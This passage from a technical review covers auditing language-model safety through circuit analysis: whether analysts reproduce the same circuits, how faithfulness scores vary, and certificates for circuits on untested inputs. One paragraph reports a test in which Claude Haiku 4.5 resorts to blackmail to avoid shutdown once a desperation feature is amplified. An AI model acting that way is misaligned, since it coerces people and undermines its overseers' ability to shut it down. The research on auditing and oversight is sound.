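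Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "a few". Fifty heads are about 5% of Llama-3's total, and a model can depend on 50 heads together without depending on any one of them. But the Qwen result does conflict with the earlier report that removing a single head made Llama-2 far less safe, perhaps because the models differ. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared three models and found the heads most closely linked to a shared refusal direction mainly in late layers in Llama and Qwen, but across middle and late layers in Gemma. In all three, removing the top five heads weakened the signal along that direction more than removing random heads did. This test did not measure whether the models stopped refusing.

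The result of a removal test also depends on what counts as success. The two studies that found refusal to be spread out counted a removal as successful only if the model still wrote coherent text. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report that removing around 200 heads made replies very short or incoherent. In one Qwen model, 46% of replies then expressed confusion about the question, compared with none after 50 removals. An auditor who counted only refusals could mistake this breakdown for the discovery of a safety circuit.

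Training also affects how many attention heads a model relies on for safety. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues switched off random heads during training, the models relied on more heads for safety and resisted jailbreaks better. This redundancy also makes safety behaviour harder to audit, because removing one component at a time reveals less of it.

### Predicting effects from outgoing connections

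Auditors can't test every combination of components, so they would like to know in advance which ones are worth testing. Researchers usually judge a feature by the texts that activate it and the words it promotes. In preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team (*Circuits Updates*), Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features that both seem to mean "green". Both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, but suppressing only one of them changes the answer. The second feature connects mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

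To test the idea more widely, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always comes first and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.457 from the activating texts alone. Adding each feature's strongest outgoing connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words the feature promotes improved it to 0.355. With three candidates, that moves the right feature from an average position of about 1.9 to about 1.7, which is a small gain, measured on only ten groups.

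In one test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 has an opportunity to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and it normally refuses. Researchers examined several features related to desperation and found only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. This shows that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, but not that a model that blackmailed without amplification would be using the same feature. Testing that would require removing the feature in a case where the model misbehaves by itself.

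Ahmad and colleagues made stronger predictions for single neurons. Using only the model's weights, they measured how closely a main neuron's output matched what each later unit reads from the residual stream. The correlation between this match and the strength of the later unit's response ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match did not predict the direction of the response, so an auditor would still have to intervene to find out whether a unit supports the main neuron or works against it.

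## Whether a second analyst would find the same circuit

All the tests so far begin with a circuit that one analyst found. If that analyst traced a chatbot's refusals to 12 heads in its late layers, and an equally competent colleague traced them to 12 heads in its early layers, both circuits might pass the tests. A developer who wanted to protect the refusal mechanism during further training would not know which heads to protect, and anyone who had read only one of the reports would see no reason for doubt. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because a second auditor would reach the same conclusion.

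Two analysts can find different circuits because they used different prompts, because they chose different settings, or because the model contains several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. Larger samples reduce the disagreement from prompts, and a common standard removes the disagreement from settings, but neither helps if several circuits fit. Analysts often don't even use the same software. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, points out that an engineer who wants a safety audit has to join several programs by hand, and that the results are difficult to reproduce.

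### Several circuits that fit equally well

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standards.

A hypothetical network shows how a second analyst could find a different circuit. It has two inputs, A and B, and should answer "yes" when exactly one is on. Four neurons contribute to a score, and the network answers "yes" if the score is at least 1.

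| A | B | Neuron 1 (A without B) | Neuron 2 (B without A) | Neuron 3 (A or B) | Neuron 4 (A and B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| on | on | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Neurons 1 and 2 give the right answer on every row without the other two, and so do neurons 3 and 4. One analyst could report that the network checks for each input alone, and another that it checks for at least one input and then rules out both. Their circuits would share no neurons. More data can't settle which is right, because the four rows already cover every possible case. Deleting either pair of neurons can't settle it either, because the network's answers stay the same.

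Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in real networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned this same task. Many circuits reproduced its answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms instead of circuits, and found that both matched the network's internal states perfectly.

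Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find one circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty on every connection that the first circuit used. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, of which they share 96. Researchers usually measure this as

overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit) = 96 / 2,351 = 4.1%

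With all other connections set to zero, each circuit still chose the right name every time. In 20 searches run without the penalty from different random starting points, only 20 connections appeared in every circuit, so the penalty was not the main reason for the low overlap.

With the penalty, 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits, and those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time. Two circuits with a low overlap can therefore be more similar than they look. Chen and colleagues reply that even the three most important connections are dispensable, because they found good circuits without them after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. When they did not split the sentences, however, they could not find a good circuit that left out all three.

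### Different prompts

Analysts can disagree even when there is only one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the circuit found depends on the sample of prompts. They drew 100 new samples from one set of prompts, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeated the whole search on each sample. The average overlap between two of the resulting circuits, across three models and three simple tasks, was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each have that overlap if they share about 72.

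The circuits vary because a connection matters much more on some prompts than on others. When the researchers patched each connection in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of its effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect. When they estimated the effects with a fast gradient method instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

A search involves many close decisions about which connections to include. Suppose one connection has an average effect of 1.0, which belongs in the circuit, and another has an average of 0.9, which just misses the cut. If both effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 and vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5, this happens about 32% of the time.

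However, many of the circuits in this study matched the full model poorly. On the resampled prompts, a circuit's prediction differed from the full model's on an average of 44% of inputs. An auditor should reject a circuit like that before checking whether a second analyst would find it.

Better scoring can remove some of the noise. Where EAP-IG applies one average gradient to the whole change in an activation, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step:

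score = sum over all steps of (gradient × change in activation during the step)

The two methods differ when an activation changes unevenly. In the earlier example, an activation adds 5.0 to the margin as it rises from 0 to 1 and nothing beyond that. Suppose it now moves from 0 to 0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4 over four steps, so the gradients at the start of the steps are 5, 5, 0 and 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 2.5 and gets 10, which is twice the true effect. The new method multiplies each step's change by its own gradient and gets 5 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 5. When Wu and colleagues drew fresh samples of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with the new method generally overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did.

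### One label for several circuits

If a model uses different circuits for two analysts' prompts, the analysts will disagree even with larger samples and better scores. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between them. Since people can phrase a request in endless ways, the researchers doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

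Méloux and colleagues saw a smaller effect in their variance study, where circuits from paraphrased prompts overlapped by 0.80 on average. They averaged over many prompts before choosing each circuit, which may have hidden differences between individual prompts. They also did not paraphrase the verb task.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit for one version of a task also works on another version. They varied four tasks, for example by using three names instead of two, and made 136 comparisons across three models. In 43 comparisons, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In a Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list recovered 93% of the full model's performance on that object but 27% on the eighth.

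A circuit can get a good faithfulness score even when it combines different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic questions with questions about which object is in which box. On their scale, a circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it is no better than having no circuit. The circuit for arithmetic alone scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. But a single circuit found from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. An analyst who saw only those two scores could easily conclude that one mechanism handles both tasks.

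The researchers propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. This separated the two versions in all seven comparisons where neither version's circuit had worked on the other. But the circuits found for the groups divided clearly along the same lines in only four of the seven, and for most other comparisons the method did not consistently beat random grouping. An auditor can use the method to generate suspicions, but then has to test them.

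"Refusal" may well cover more than one circuit, since Liu and colleagues found partly different neurons for suicide prompts and for harmful requests in general. Two analysts who collected different kinds of harmful request could therefore publish conflicting reports on "the refusal circuit", even if each was right about their own prompts.

### Different scores for the same circuit

Analysts who agree on a circuit can still disagree about how faithful it is. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices behind every such score:

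- the kind of component
- whether to alter a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

It compares seven earlier studies, and no two of them made the same six choices.

Whether a test keeps components' whole outputs or only single connections can greatly change the result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examined a core of connections shared by a set of circuits in five Pythia models. With only those connections active, accuracy was between 12% and 62%. When the researchers also kept the same components' other outgoing connections active, accuracy was between 51% and 99%. In the largest model, it rose by 85 percentage points.

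Scores also swing from prompt to prompt, and Wu and colleagues argue that the most extreme swings come from the way researchers normalise the score. They measure

unfaithfulness = |1 − (circuit's effect / full model's effect)|

where the effect is the change in the output between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If the full model's effect is 0.50 and the circuit's is 0.30, unfaithfulness is 0.4. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.21, it is 20. The gap between circuit and model is 0.20 in both cases, but in the second the formula divides it by almost nothing.

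Wu and colleagues found one prompt with a score of about 20 in a set where most scores were low. Across their tests, extreme scores usually came from prompts where the full model's effect was near zero, and the gap on those prompts tended to be smaller than on other prompts. An auditor can avoid a false alarm by reporting this gap as well as the ratio used as the score.

### Mahale's grid of 15,840 analyses

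Mahale measured how much an audit's conclusion changes when many defensible choices vary together. Using GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Mahale varied the scoring method, the replacement value, the way of corrupting prompts, the evaluation metric, the cut-off for the circuit's size, the prompt format and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the study, fixing the plan and the thresholds for success before running the main analysis.

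The plan contained 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the cut-off and 8,279 did not. A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the EU AI Act's documentation rules. The statement gives the part of the network that dominates the circuit (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size (sparse, moderate or distributed), so nine statements are possible.

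Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements. If ten analysts examine a model and five answer "early", three "late" and two "middle", they form 45 pairs. Ten pairs agree on "early", three on "late" and one on "middle", 14 in all. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

The study also proposes a rule for when a statement is reliable enough to file:

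share of analyses that give the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.20, at least eight of the ten analysts must agree. The group above fails because only five do. The rule is less strict than it may sound, because a group that split eight to two would pass even though 16 of its 45 pairs of analysts, or 36%, would disagree.

GPT-2's circuits failed it easily. The commonest statement covered only 41.1% of the analyses, about half of what the loosest tolerance requires, and attributed the behaviour to early layers. The next commonest, at 28.5%, attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits had an overlap of 4%. Agreeing on a single setting in advance would not have helped much:

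| What all the analysts have in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the model and task | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Prompt format | 72.3% |
| Way of corrupting prompts | 70.9% |
| Cut-off | 70.7% |
| Scoring method | 70.2% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The last row shows how much of the disagreement comes from size. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%, and the program will describe their sizes differently. Mahale acknowledges this distortion, which reversed the comparison with random circuits. Over the whole grid, random circuits of matching sizes gave more consistent statements than the discovered ones,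 with a flip rate of 67.7%. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones, so the searches do pick up something real about the model.

The largest circuits lower the overall disagreement rate to about 27%. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, and so did random circuits of those sizes, because circuits that large spread across the whole network. At each size up to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

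Other features of the study make 73.2% a doubtful estimate of how often two careful auditors would disagree. The smallest circuits chose the right name only about 51% of the time, no better than guessing, and a careful auditor would reject them. More than half the grid produced no circuit, and these losses were uneven across the four metrics, so one metric supplied 52% of the surviving circuits. On the other hand, real analysts have more options than the single software library Mahale used. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but had not yet run it.

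### Whether different circuits do the same thing

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation. If so, disagreement about connections would matter less. In its main task, the model sees a series of words, then ten unrelated words, then the start of the series again, and has to supply the next word. In each of five Pythia models, the researchers ran ACDC three times on each of four groups of words, from rare to common, and three times on a mixture, which produced 75 circuits.

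In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs on the same group of words. Yet a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test prompts as on its own. The researchers also added connections that ACDC had selected for only one group of words to the common core. These connections improved accuracy on the other groups by 81% to 97% as much as on that group, which suggests that they were not specialised for it.

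A control experiment suggests that this test can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Connections specific to one of these mechanisms did not help with the other.

Mahale responds with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

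Two of Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences, meaning both got the name right or both got it wrong. Unrelated circuits with the same accuracies would agree on about 59.7%, so kappa is 0.006 / 0.403, or 0.015. Two versions of one mechanism should tend to fail on the same sentences, but these circuits did so barely more often than chance.

This reply is weaker than it looks for the smallest circuits, because their outputs were guesses, which agree only by chance. But kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even where the circuits were correct about 95% of the time.

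Correcting for chance also weakens one of the arguments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In every model but the smallest, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But those circuits had average accuracies of 88% to 96%, and two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The agreement is therefore little evidence of a common mechanism, and the argument depends on the transfer tests, which are much stronger evidence.

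The two studies also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words, using one method with a cut-off that gave reasonably accurate circuits, whereas Mahale changed the method. Both results are consistent with the idea that an analyst who reruns one good method will get circuits that look different but work alike, while analysts who use different methods may get circuits that don't work alike. Neither study examined a safety behaviour, but SafeEvo's refusal circuits also differed widely from one search to the next, so the problem probably isn't confined to simple language tasks.

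### What an auditor can do

Under Mahale's protocol, whoever files the statement, such as the model's developer, starts by listing every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishing the program that turns circuits into statements. The filer then reports the most common statement's share across all combinations of settings, the flip rate, how many analyses failed under each setting, and how the results change within groups such as circuits of equal size. Nobody has to decide which setting is correct. But whoever writes the list can influence the result, since a short list of similar settings will easily produce agreement. It would be safer for an independent auditor to write the list, or at least check it for missing settings.

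The auditor also needs to repeat the search on new samples of prompts. Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three runs, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the connections that most runs select. Certification methods are meant to add a formal guarantee to this kind of repetition. Repeating the search can be slow with ACDC. The 75 circuits took about 736 hours on graphics processors, or roughly ten hours each, so 100 resamples for one circuit would take about 1,000 hours. Gradient methods are much faster but noisier.

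If the circuits differ, the auditor should test each one on the prompts used to find the others. Circuits that work on one another's prompts may be versions of the same mechanism. If each circuit works only on the prompts used to find it, the auditor should split the behaviour into narrower ones and report a circuit for each.

Agreement does not make a result correct, because analysts who use the same faulty program will get the same wrong answer. Claims about where a circuit lies, such as Mahale's, are especially vulnerable to these problems. A claim such as "removing these components cut the attack success rate from 90% to 5% on these prompts" stays true even if a colleague finds a different set that works equally well. But it doesn't establish that the model has no other way to produce the behaviour. To establish that, the auditor would have to search again for a circuit that avoids the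 components already found, as Chen and colleagues did with their penalty.

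## Certifying a circuit on untested inputs

Even if every analyst finds the same circuit, they have tested it on only a finite set of prompts. A developer's claim that a model won't help anyone build a weapon must also hold for prompts that nobody has written yet. Researchers have tried to narrow this gap with certificates, though none covers every prompt a user could type. A certificate extends a result beyond the tested cases and gives either a limit on the chance of error or the exact range of inputs covered.

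### Average and worst-case faithfulness

Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average, which can hide a consistent failure. Suppose a refusal circuit matches the full model on 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the ten exceptions are all about poisons. The average is 99%, but the circuit probably leaves out whatever the model uses to recognise poisons.

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits: the IOI circuit, one for completing code documentation and one for choosing a later year. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones. For each of the million pairs, they ran the circuit on the ordinary prompt while setting activations in the rest of the model to their values on the corrupted prompt. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output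 and the full model's.

| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Code documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the full model were certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that name a probability of about 0.6%, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of about one in 2.3 million.

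Even the averages are poor, partly because this test is harsher than the usual one. In the original IOI data, the two prompts in a pair differed only in the names they contained. In this test, they could also differ in the place and the object, so the activations from outside the circuit were more misleading.

The worst cases are still informative because they are ordinary sentences. For IOI, many of them involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit are dormant in most contexts but become active when the sentence is romantic. Their data included only eight objects, so other objects might cause failures too. For code documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to predict a parameter called "file" that appeared only in that prompt. The later-year circuit had no comparable failures, and its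 most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

An auditor can calculate how many random tests it takes to detect a failure of a given frequency. If a circuit fails on 5% of inputs, the chance that 59 random inputs all miss the failure is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The same confidence takes about 3,000 tests for a failure on one input in a thousand, and about 3 million for one in a million. At a one-in-a-million failure rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would still fail about 100 times a day.

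Auditors can also search for inputs that make a circuit fail. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) described an early method for doing this. The researchers found the part of GPT-2 small that predicts acronyms, automatically generated inputs that made it fail, and used those inputs to locate the vulnerable components. Their next aim was to generate adversarial inputs that read as meaningful text. A search like this can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none.

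Certificates offer firmer guarantees, though each covers only one kind of untested case:

| Certificate | What may change | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | A few examples in the dataset used to find the circuit | The chosen components would still win a majority vote | Whether the circuit is correct |
| Formal proof | Inputs or replacement activations, within a small region | The circuit's output stays close to the model's | Everything outside the region |
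| Statistical | Prompts drawn at random from a stated population | An average or a success rate is above a threshold, with a limited chance of error | Rare and hostile prompts |

### Stability when the dataset changes

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that a circuit depends on a few examples in the dataset. Its method works with any search algorithm. It deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions. Each run counts as a vote on every component.

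Suppose an auditor has 100 harmful requests and does 1,000 runs, each producing one circuit. In each run, every request is deleted with probability 0.6, leaving about 40. A head that appears in 980 of the 1,000 circuits goes into the certified circuit, and one that appears in only ten stays out. If a head appears in 700, the method abstains, and the auditor leaves the head out as unstable.

The guarantee follows from counting the runs that a change to the dataset could affect. If someone replaces one request, that request was absent from 60% of the runs anyway, and those runs give the same result as before. In the worst case, the head disappears from all the others. A head with at least 95% of the votes therefore keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of the runs are certain to be unaffected, so the vote could fall to 31%. In general, the guarantee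 covers r changes as long as

(deletion probability)^r ≥ 1.5 − (share of votes required)

With the values above, the right-hand side is 0.55 and r is 1. If the auditor deletes 99% of the examples in each run, r rises to 59, the largest value Anani and colleagues report. Deleting that many requires a large dataset, since 10,000 prompts would leave only about 100 for each search.

The theorem is worded a little too strongly. It states that the decision on each certified component stays the same after the dataset is edited, but the calculation only guarantees the component a majority. If its vote fell to 55%, repeating the procedure on the edited dataset would lead to an abstention.

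The method usually produces smaller circuits. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit answered every question correctly with 12.9% of the model's connections, while the circuit from the ordinary search needed 30%. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, certified circuits reached 91% accuracy and ordinary ones 85%. Because most of the calculations could be reused, 1,000 runs took only about 2.4 times as long as one.

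The most striking results, on image classifiers, need more caution. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Certified circuits that are so much more accurate than the model are also not reproducing its behaviour, and an auditor needs to understand the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

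Stability also can't correct for a gap in the data. If the auditor never collected any requests about poisons, the certified circuit may consistently leave out the components that handle them. The guarantee would cover adding one such request, or 59 at most, but not a new category of harm.

### Proof over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of its model's output on infinitely many inputs. They take a few images and allow every pixel to change by up to a small amount, which defines a continuous region around each image. The bound holds throughout each region.

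To check this, they place the model and the circuit side by side in one network, so that both receive the same input. They then run a verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's output. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such limits through every layer, and divides the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose to decide whether the circuit passes. The circuit passes if its outputs can never differ from the model's by more than the tolerance.

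A similar construction deals with the choice of replacement values. The verifier considers every combination of activations that inputs in the region could produce in the components outside the circuit, rather than setting those components to zero or an average. The auditor therefore doesn't have to defend one replacement value.

The search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn. It permanently removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the model. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that checks agreement only on the sample images. The table shows how many circuits from the sampling search agreed with the model throughout the region, and how long it took to find a proved circuit.

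| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuits that held | Average time for a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 991 seconds |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 2,971 seconds |
| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 180 seconds |

The sampling search took less than a second on average, and its circuits were only slightly smaller. When the researchers varied the replacement activations instead of the inputs, circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements held in 33% to 63% of cases. Agreement on a few samples is therefore weak evidence of agreement even on nearly identical inputs.

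Larger regions require larger circuits. For handwritten digits, the proved circuit had about 16 of the 31 neurons when each pixel could change by 0.01, and about 29 when each could change by 0.05. For the aircraft network, the search could remove almost no filters once the allowed change rose from 0.005 to 0.01. Circuits this large are faithful, but they explain very little because they contain nearly the whole network.

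Proofs also make it possible to say precisely what a "minimal" circuit is. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, A and B. Component 1 copies B. Components 2 and 3 each copy A. Components 4 and 5 are on when exactly one of A and B is on, and component 6 is always off. The network's output is on when an odd number of components are on, which always makes it equal to B. Several circuits give the same output:

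| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | 1 |

The usual test for minimality removes components one at a time. For example, a circuit of components 1, 2 and 3 would pass if components 2 and 3 cancel each other out, even though removing both changes nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this mistake if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this is true.

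They also calculate a lower limit on a circuit's size. If every circuit that omits component A fails, and so does every circuit that omits both B and C, a faithful circuit must contain A and at least one of B and C, so it needs at least two components.

The method is a long way from working on a large language model. Verification is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method rises steeply with network size in the worst case. The researchers limited each query to 45 seconds, and between 1% and 5% of their checks on sampled circuits timed out. The search also needs a query for every component. Even if a verifier could answer each query about a language model in 45 seconds, checking 350,208 neurons would take about six months.

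Text causes a further difficulty because rewording a harmful request changes its tokens and may move the prompt far outside any small region around the original, where a proof about that region would not cover it. A small region around a photograph contains many realistic inputs, since a slightly altered photograph still shows the same thing.

### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

For language models, auditors have to rely on random samples, and they often look at the results as they come in. An auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every prompt, and stops as soon as the result looks good, will make false claims more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to be misled by a lucky run.

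A betting scheme solves this problem. Suppose the auditor wants to claim that an intervention succeeds more than 90% of the time. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, after each success, and by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, after each failure. If the true success rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is

0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1

so the money doesn't grow on average, and if the rate is lower, it tends to shrink. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. An auditor who makes the claim only after reaching $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of making it when it is false.

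*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this idea to existing scores, such as the share of the margin that a patch restores. The size of each bet depends on the earlier results, so the method can need fewer samples when the scores vary little. For a 13-head version of the IOI circuit, the method needed 102 samples to certify that patching restores at least 90% of the margin on average, and 357 to certify 95%. An older formula that doesn't account for how much the scores vary needed 1,875 samples to certify 90%.

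A circuit that restores the whole margin on nine prompts out of ten and none of it on the tenth would meet the 90% standard, so an auditor still has to check the worst cases separately.

The result also depends on which interventions the auditor samples. Asiaee tested compressed versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test swapped activations between two images and checked whether the compressed and full networks still gave the same answer. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version agreed with the full network 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, the same version agreed only 69% of the time, and none of the 12 versions reached 90%. "Certified at 90%" therefore means little unless the auditor also says which interventions were sampled.

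Asiaee's method lets an auditor focus tests on likely failures without distorting the average. If a suspicious kind of intervention makes up 1% of the population but 10% of the auditor's tests, each of those results gets a weight of one tenth. The method is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good circuit. In one case, it raised the number of runs needed from 64 to 131. Asiaee also says that the method estimates a chosen score reliably but cannot show that the score measures the right thing.

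### The minimum cost of a claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculated the least evidence that any valid certificate needs. They start from the information distance, D*, between the model and the nearest model for which the claim would be false. D* measures how much evidence each test provides, on average, for telling the two apart. If α is the accepted chance of asserting a false claim, then

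minimum average number of tests = log(1/α) / D*

where log is the natural logarithm. For a claim that a success rate is above a threshold t, when the true rate is p, the distance is

D* = p × log(p / t) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − t))

This is the average growth per test in the logarithm of the auditor's money in the betting scheme. With a true rate of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.90, a success adds 0.054 to the logarithm and a failure subtracts 0.693. The average gain is 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693, or about 0.0167. The logarithm has to reach log(20), or about 3.0, so the minimum is about 180 tests.

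The cost rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold. For a threshold of 0.90 and an α of 0.05, the minimums are:

| True success rate | D* | Minimum tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.071 | 42 |
| 0.95 | 0.017 | 180 |
| 0.91 | 0.00057 | 5,200 |
| 0.901 | 0.0000056 | 540,000 |

When the true rate is close to the claimed threshold, making the gap between them ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many tests. An auditor can save a lot of work by making a weaker claim. For example, if the true rate is 0.95, a claim that it exceeds 0.80 needs only about 32 tests.

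If D* is zero, no number of tests is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback between its units and the other a simple chain. Their outputs follow exactly the same pattern, so testing the outputs can't reveal which network an auditor has. Recording a single internal unit, however, gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. This is a strong argument for white-box access when a claim is about how a model works, though many safety claims are only about what it does.

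### The live audits

He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on the IOI task, country capitals and multiple-choice questions. In each test, they patched a small set of attention heads, replacing the heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. The patch succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. A typical claim was that patching some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time.

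For each model and task, the researchers searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates. Before running any live tests, they recorded the claims, the candidate sets and the predicted number of tests. Only evidence from the live tests counted, so the certificate's validity did not depend on how they had found the candidates.

The correction for testing several candidates per claim gave the most promising ones more weight. The first candidate had a weight of 1/2, so its evidence had to reach 40 instead of 20. This raised the minimum number of tests by only about a quarter, because the minimum grows with the logarithm of the threshold. The sixth candidate had a weight of 1/42, so its evidence had to reach 840, which more than doubled the minimum.

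The researchers audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 tests for each. The number of tests was within the range they had predicted for 89% of the certified claims, and the median was three times the theoretical minimum. The three claims they failed to certify all had a 98% threshold and came from the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded between 98.04% and 98.10% of the time. Certifying a set that succeeds 98.04% of the time takes at least about 730,000 tests, and the researchers' limit was 200,000.

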